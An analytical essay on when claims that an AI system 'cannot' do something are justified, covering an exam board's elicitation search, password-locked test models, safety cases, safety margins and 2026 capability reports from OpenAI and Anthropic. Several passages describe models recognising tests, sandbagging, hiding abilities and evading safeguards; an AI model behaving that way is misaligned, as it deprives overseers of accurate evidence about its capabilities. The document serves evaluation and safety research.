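To check its grading program, the board has a stronger model, which candidates can't use in the exam, answer 60 exercises. Accountants judge 42 of the answers correct, but the program accepts only 27 of those. It rejects the other 15 because they identify the payment by its date and amount instead of its reference number. Without this control, the board would have counted the assistant's correct answers as failures whenever they identified payments the same way.

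Testing the system on an easier version of the task is also a useful check. METR expects success rates near 100% on the easiest tasks and lower rates on harder ones, so a low score on easy tasks may mean the elicitation is poor. The assistant finds 19 of 20 crude frauds, such as two payments for the same invoice, so it can evidently read the files. The International Network also recommends comparing some results with published scores, because a provider may be running a compressed or misconfigured version of the model.

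### Searching until the score levels off

With these repairs, the assistant finds 8 of the 140 false payments in the tuning set, or about 6%, so the original sentence is false if "cannot" means "never does". The board tries twelve set-ups with different instructions and worked examples, and records them all, including those it discards. The seventh finds 14 false payments (10%), and none of the next five does better. The score is the same at two million tokens as at four million, so the result probably doesn't depend on the exam's exact limit.

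METR's stopping rule requires evaluators to have dealt with all the spurious failures they found in tuning. They must also have dealt with every major kind of failure, or the five most important causes if new kinds keep appearing. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

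The score may have stopped rising only because the board has run out of ideas for prompts, so the board also fine-tunes the assistant on ten worked solutions, which no candidate could do. The fine-tuned model finds 13 of the other 130 false payments, again 10%.

Whether it uses prompting or fine-tuning, the exam board still judges the model by its answers, which may be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Examining a model's internal activity might reveal this, but the board is unlikely to have the necessary access.

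### Hidden abilities and outside teams

The stronger model's ability wasn't hidden, so this control can't show how often the board's search would miss a hidden ability. METR suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model as an optional check. The board borrows ten such models from a research group. Each finds about 30% of the false payments with its password and almost none without it. Following the same procedure without the passwords, the board gets nine of the ten to 20% or more.

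The estimated detection rate is 90%, but with only ten models its 95% lower bound is about 61%. If the board started with an even chance that some permitted prompt gets the assistant to 20%, the failed search would lower that chance to about 9% at a detection rate of 90%, or 28% at 61%. Even 28% may be too low if natural hidden abilities are harder to bring out than built-in ones.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. The board gives three outsiders its records and two weeks to improve the score. They raise it to 18 of 140 (13%) by telling the assistant to write a program that compares each supplier's bank details across invoices. The four extra successes could be chance, but a candidate might think of the same method, so the board adopts the method.

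If an outside team had no real opportunity to succeed, its failure adds little evidence that the system cannot do the task. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time.

Finally, the board runs the outsiders' set-up once on each of the 56 unused exercises. The set-up finds five false payments (9%), with a 95% upper bound of about 18%. With six successes, the bound would have been just over 20%, and the board would have needed more exercises to support its claim. The board can now replace the original sentence with a narrower claim: "As of September 2026, we and an outside team found no prompt that gets the exam's assistant, with its tools and up to four million tokens, to find the false payment in 20% of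 our exercises. The best set-up found 5 of 56. Our search exposed the ability in nine of ten models built to hide it."

### What to report

VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, lists what a paper should disclose so that readers can tell what its authors tested. Here are its 13 items with the board's possible entries:

| Item | The board's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | The developer's full identifier |
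| 2. Provider and access method | The developer's own service, with the exam's settings |
| 3. Dates of access or testing | 24 August to 25 September 2026 |
| 4. Model tier and reason for choosing it | Mid-priced, because the exam software includes no other |
| 5. Capability frame (which models the claim covers) | This model only |
| 6. Comparator | A stronger model, with its identifier |
| 7. Reasoning mode | On |
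| 8. Reasoning effort or budget | Highest setting, up to four million tokens |
| 9. Tools and retrieval | Spreadsheets and code, no web search |
| 10. Scaffolding | The exam software |
| 11. Prompting strategy | Every prompt tried, with its score |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Default settings, one run per exercise in the final test |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence, with caveats | The narrower sentence |

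Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. Most papers could meet all three in about two sentences. Their separate specification uses items 1 and 3 instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. For a "cannot" claim, the date should be one of the required items, because readers need it to tell which methods appeared too late for the testers to try.

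VERSIO-AI improves reporting, but it can't make up for a poor search. None of the 13 items requires a positive control or a review of transcripts. The board member could have filled in every row accurately after the first twenty failures, while the software was still cutting off the accounts.

Official guidance covers more of the testing process. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft in January 2026, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's document builds on that draft but excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it contains no rule for when a set of failures justifies "cannot".

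### Does this make every denial unprovable?

A critic could object that some prompt always remains untried, so no amount of work will justify "cannot". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, partly agrees, arguing that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which evaluators have done enough. METR notes that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week.

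The objection is right about proof, but the board can make a useful decision without it. The board now knows roughly how often its search would miss an ability of the size it cares about, which it didn't know after the first twenty failures. Doctors can likewise rely on a scan that finds nine in ten tumours, because they know how often it misses one.

How much effort is enough depends on who might overturn the claim. The Google DeepMind paper describes putting in more effort than a likely attacker would as probably too cautious, and leaves the question open. Two teams working for five weeks have probably done more than any one candidate will. But candidates can share prompts, so the board should compare its effort with their combined effort.

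The reply is weaker when a model may be concealing an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that a model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help then, though changing the evaluator can. A "cannot" claim based only on a model's answers therefore assumes that the model is cooperating. The board can reasonably assume this about an assistant's bookkeeping, but it is harder to defend for an ability the model might have a reason to hide.

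Some researchers already limit their negative claims to what they tested. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports that no result passed all of its tests for alignment between language models and brain activity. The same tests detected signals that the researchers had planted in artificial data, and the paper does not rule out success with future models or better recordings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found that four small models did not fully express information that a classifier could read from their internal activity. It limits this finding to the conditions it tested and does not claim that other prompts or training would fail.

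The full procedure takes a lot of work. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do its kind of elicitation within a month. A board member with only an afternoon could still have written an accurate sentence: "On 24 August 2026, the assistant failed all twenty exercises with this prompt, and in twelve of them the software had cut off the accounts."

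## Can a safety argument rest on inability?

A safety argument can rest on inability while the system is far from able to cause the harm and its developer can still withdraw the system. The argument gets weaker as systems improve, and it is hardest to sustain for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The exam board could defend its claim because the claim covered only one product, one token limit, one success rate and one date. A developer who wants to release a model on the grounds that it cannot help anyone attack a power grid can narrow its claim much less. A claim limited to the prompts and tools the developer tried might be accurate, but it would not show that the release is safe.

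### From risk models to a test result

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation write *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and describes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

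Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks for developers to fill in. Several of them worked at AISI, whose name was then the AI Safety Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists *risk models*, which are ways the system might lead to serious harm. Each has an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
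2. The developer examines at least the easiest ones, because a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses security puzzles like those in InterCode-CTF.
4. The developer finds out how well people of different skill levels do on the puzzles with only a web search, and sets pass marks accordingly.
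5. The developer tests the system. The claim survives if the system doesn't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, the next level up.
6. The developer argues that the elicitation was thorough, so the low score reflects what the system can do.

Clymer and colleagues add two premises. The system must remain unable throughout the deployment window, the period the safety case covers. The red team, which looks for harmful uses, must be about as good at finding them as the system's users will be.

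Each step depends on an assumption that wider conditions could defeat:

| Step | What has to be true | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The developer has found the easiest ways to do harm | Somebody finds an easier one |
| Proxy tasks | Nobody can do the harm without the tested skill | A method that doesn't need the skill |
| Evaluation | The tests cover the ways people will use the system | A skilled attacker builds an agent around the model |
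| Elicitation | No available set-up would reach the pass mark | Better prompts, tools or training data, or a larger token budget |
| Deployment window | The system stays unable until the next review | New scaffolds, or fine-tuning after release |

Proxy tasks are easy to get wrong. In one of Clymer and colleagues' illustrations, the danger is a system that survives and copies itself on the internet while it builds up money. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. A system that failed might still earn money some other way, so the failure would be weak evidence that it can't do the dangerous thing. Another of their illustrations has a better proxy. The danger is that terrorists get instructions for biological weapons from a chatbot, and the proxy is a set of questions about those weapons. A system that does badly on the questions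 is unlikely to write accurate instructions.

A proxy task used to support a "cannot" claim should also be no harder than the real attack, since a system might fail a harder task and still manage the attack. But Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on.

Starting with the easiest attacks assumes that AI systems and people find the same things easy. This is only roughly true, as GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length showed, so a system might fail at an attack that people find simple and succeed at one they find hard.

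The template covers only known kinds of attack in this way. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and a procedure for taking the system offline in an emergency. They note that this could fail because harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, or because developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product.

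### Why a wrong "cannot" costs more than in research

Researchers once wrote that language models cannot plan, and nobody was harmed when later models refuted the claim. But when a safety argument relies on a model being unable to do something, the person who finds a prompt that makes the model do it may be an attacker, who has no reason to publish it.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a system causes a catastrophe during the deployment window. How thorough a search must be to support that figure depends on how likely the system was thought to have the dangerous ability before the search, and how likely that ability, if present, is to lead to a catastrophe. In the invented cases below, the search finds nothing, and Bayes' rule gives the detection rate it needed.

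| Chance of the ability before the search | Chance that the ability leads to catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of the ability afterwards | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.2% | 80% |

To show a detection rate of 99.8% with 95% confidence, testers would need to find the hidden ability in every one of about 1,500 models known to have one. The exam board had ten such models and missed the ability in one, which was good enough for deciding about an exercise. For the last row of the table, fourteen consecutive detections would be enough. An inability argument therefore works best for a model that already seemed unlikely to be dangerous.

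A claim of inability also has to stay true as people build new tools around the model. Clymer and colleagues note that advances in scaffolding (in which they include step-by-step prompting) have substantially raised what language models can do, and that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. If someone had based a safety case on GPT-4 Turbo's low scores in Meta's security tests, the Naptime scaffold would have invalidated it within months.

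A system that keeps learning after release could also change by itself. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making steps it did not know before.

### Safety margins

One reply is to require a *margin of safety* by showing that the system is far from the dangerous ability, not just short of it. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a system can do only the easier ones, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version it can do and the dangerous task itself. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend setting the pass mark low enough that the system would still not be dangerous after some improvement following release.

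Suppose a model can do cyber tasks that take a skilled person half an hour, and the danger begins with tasks that take eight hours. The margin is a factor of 16, or four doublings. Raising the token cap alone increased AISI's time-horizon estimate for the best models about sevenfold. A similar gain would use up nearly three of the four doublings, leaving the developer a little over one for better scaffolds, fine-tuning and anything else people invent during the deployment window.

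If the developer had already tested with the larger budget, the measured score would include that gain, and the whole margin would be available for later improvements. A margin is therefore meaningful only when it starts from the best score evaluators could get. Adding a margin to the result of a quick test mostly makes up for the evaluators' lack of effort.

Margins also work better when an ability develops gradually. In AISI's simulated network attack, the number of steps completed rose well before the budget reached the level at which the first model finished, but a count of completed attacks would have suggested a large margin right up to that level. A developer should therefore measure partial progress, because a score of zero on the whole task is weak evidence of how far a model is from completing it.

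Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong and practical today, but give them the lowest rating for how well they apply to more powerful systems. Their example of a safe model is GPT-2. They argue that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough on the internet to support itself. If it did, no safety margin would be enough, and the developer would have to base the safety argument on control or trustworthiness instead.

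### Testing again after release

Developers don't have to predict every future tool if a safety case covers only a limited period. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor safety cases continuously and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines them, and that developers be required to get a new assessment to extend the deployment window.

For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, this is a good answer to gradual change, but it leaves a delay. If a developer tests every six months and a powerful new scaffold appears at a random time, people can use it for three months on average before the next test. Watching public leaderboards for new methods, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, would shorten the delay, but attackers may keep their best methods private.

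The developer also has to act on what it learns. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that it would take at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Three smaller claims support it, including that the company would switch the system off within a day of learning that its safety case had failed. The paper assigns the three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 43%, before allowing for doubts about how the evidence bears on them.

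None of this works for open weights. A developer can retest a model that people have already downloaded and find that it is dangerous, but it can't take the copies back. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight about risks.

The developer of an open-weight model has fewer alternatives to an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. That leaves inability as the main argument, and it has to cover every later scaffold and every dataset anyone uses for fine-tuning. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supported such a claim fairly well for 2025 methods. A similar claim about a model much closer to dangerous capabilities would need a far larger margin, because nobody could correct a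 mistake after releasing the weights.

### How well experts can search

Goemans and colleagues match the amount of elicitation to the attacker. Light elicitation may be enough for a risk model about unskilled people, but a risk model about a well-funded group requires the best known methods. Their rule for when to stop is similar to METR's, and an independent reviewer checks the records.

A safety argument can rest on inability if the evaluators are better at drawing out the model's capabilities than anyone the claim covers. They are probably better than a technical non-expert but may not be better than a government. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities, which could provide better training examples than the evaluators have. The model might also sandbag, and fine-tuning only partly solves that problem.

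Experts can also look for weaknesses in the argument itself. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might not hold a *defeater*, and Goemans and colleagues name eight in their template. Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of 19 questions for finding more, in four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage, and cognitive biases. These are some of their examples, slightly shortened:

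| Question | Example of a problem or remedy |
|---|---|
| Does any step assume the conclusion? | The designers of a test assumed that AI systems lack the ability |
| Do key terms keep their meaning? | "Uplift" means something stricter in the main claim than in the evidence |
| Has the team looked for evidence against its claim? | The proxy task is unusually hard, so the team replaces it with an easier one |
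| Is the team overconfident in its method? | Similar methods have missed abilities before |
| Could attackers have tools nobody knows about? | A sophisticated group uses undisclosed AI software |

The checklist would catch some real mistakes, including the exam board's habit of changing the meaning of "cannot". But a team can answer every question without having searched well. Asking whether a method is overrated does not show by how much, and no checklist can include a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

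Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the team, and ideally outside the company, try to defeat the argument. They cite a review of a missile defence system in which outsiders found a risk of accidental launch. Such reviewers, like the outside team that improved on the exam board's best prompt, help most when they have enough time and access to succeed.

They also tried to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold, using fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies gave seven defeaters a 62–73% chance and the eighth, that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning, 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the method is consistent. Copies of one small model are likely to share the same mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence about the defeaters.

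For a fragment of the safety case with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more parts. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that all of them must hold, and Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. But two inability arguments that rely on the same elicitation team are not independent, because one prompt the team missed could defeat both.

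### An objection from safety engineers

Other industries don't usually argue that a product is safe because tests found no problem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduce the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They complain that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on release, and they want developers to include evidence from the choice of training data to retirement.

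If developers had a reason from a model's design to expect that it lacks an ability, that reason would also apply to prompts nobody has tried, just as Dijkstra's reasoning from a program's structure applies to inputs nobody has tested. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer can trace dangerous knowledge about weapons to the training data, reduce it there, and then add safeguards for whatever remains.

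At present such reasons are much weaker for language models than for aircraft engines. For example, OpenAI's filtering of biology texts did not make gpt-oss clearly worse at biology than o4-mini, so a developer could not have inferred from the filtering alone that the model lacked biology skills. Design decisions can support test results but can't yet replace them.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. They are right, because evidence that a company monitors for new attacks shows at best that the company would notice one and respond, not that the system cannot carry one out.

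Feakins and colleagues' complaint about the focus on release is less fair to the two papers from 2024. The template includes monitoring and an emergency shutdown, and Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this literature mentions such steps but think it covers them in too little depth.

### From "unable" to "cannot rule out"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI claimed that one model could not do something dangerous, then said that the next one could. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a Critical level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

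OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's safety tests, placed the model below the Critical level. The model could find flaws and pieces of attacks, but in testing GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. This is a typical inability claim, and the qualification "in testing" is easy to overlook.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, was Critical. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that OpenAI believed it did.

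When evaluators say they "cannot rule out" an ability, they have not shown that the model has it, but they no longer trust the argument that the model lacks it. Before settling the question, OpenAI tightened security, added monitoring of the model's reasoning, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

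This is a sensible way to deal with the asymmetry when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. After the exam board's careful search, there was still a 9–28% chance that some prompt would work. A developer in the same position would take precautions, even though the evidence favoured "cannot".

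By September, OpenAI could report that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks from known flaws. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI then built a version from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. With experts directing the tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

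A few successes like these are enough to refute "cannot attack any hardened system", but the Critical threshold refers to many systems. OpenAI's published examples are one browser and one operating system, so part of the conclusion is still an extrapolation. If the extrapolation is wrong, users will face some unnecessary restrictions.

OpenAI then based its case for releasing Astra on safeguards and the model's behaviour. It limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, and reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, because the developer has to show that users cannot evade the safeguards. The same asymmetry therefore applies. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the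 refusals, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The real risk is lower because OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, but no fixed set of test requests can show that these measures work against every user.

Anthropic has continued to argue partly from inability, in cautious terms. Its *System Card* (22 September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, on the grounds that it has not overcome several weaknesses that had disqualified another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. This is better evidence than a low overall score, because readers can ask whether a scaffold or a knowledgeable helper could make up for each weakness. If one could, the argument would fail even though the model had not changed.

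On cyber risk, the same document reports "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This describes only what Anthropic observed, so how reassuring it is depends on how hard the company looked. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as the related Claude Fable models, so the company does not rely on inability alone.

The standard can also change while the wording stays the same. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. Two successive reports that a model is "below the threshold" may therefore mean different things, since raising a threshold can turn "can" into "cannot" even if the model hasn't changed. One of the report's main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act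 harmfully without anyone noticing. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. In AI self-improvement, it rates Sol below High and Astra as High, which makes Astra the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public.

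So OpenAI's case still relies partly on inability, both for the Critical level in biology and for Sol's ability to improve AI systems. But the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its low scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that its results on some biology tests had dropped slightly and that sandbagging worries him in general. He doubts that the new models deserve a Critical rating in biology, "but I am not so confident that they don't".
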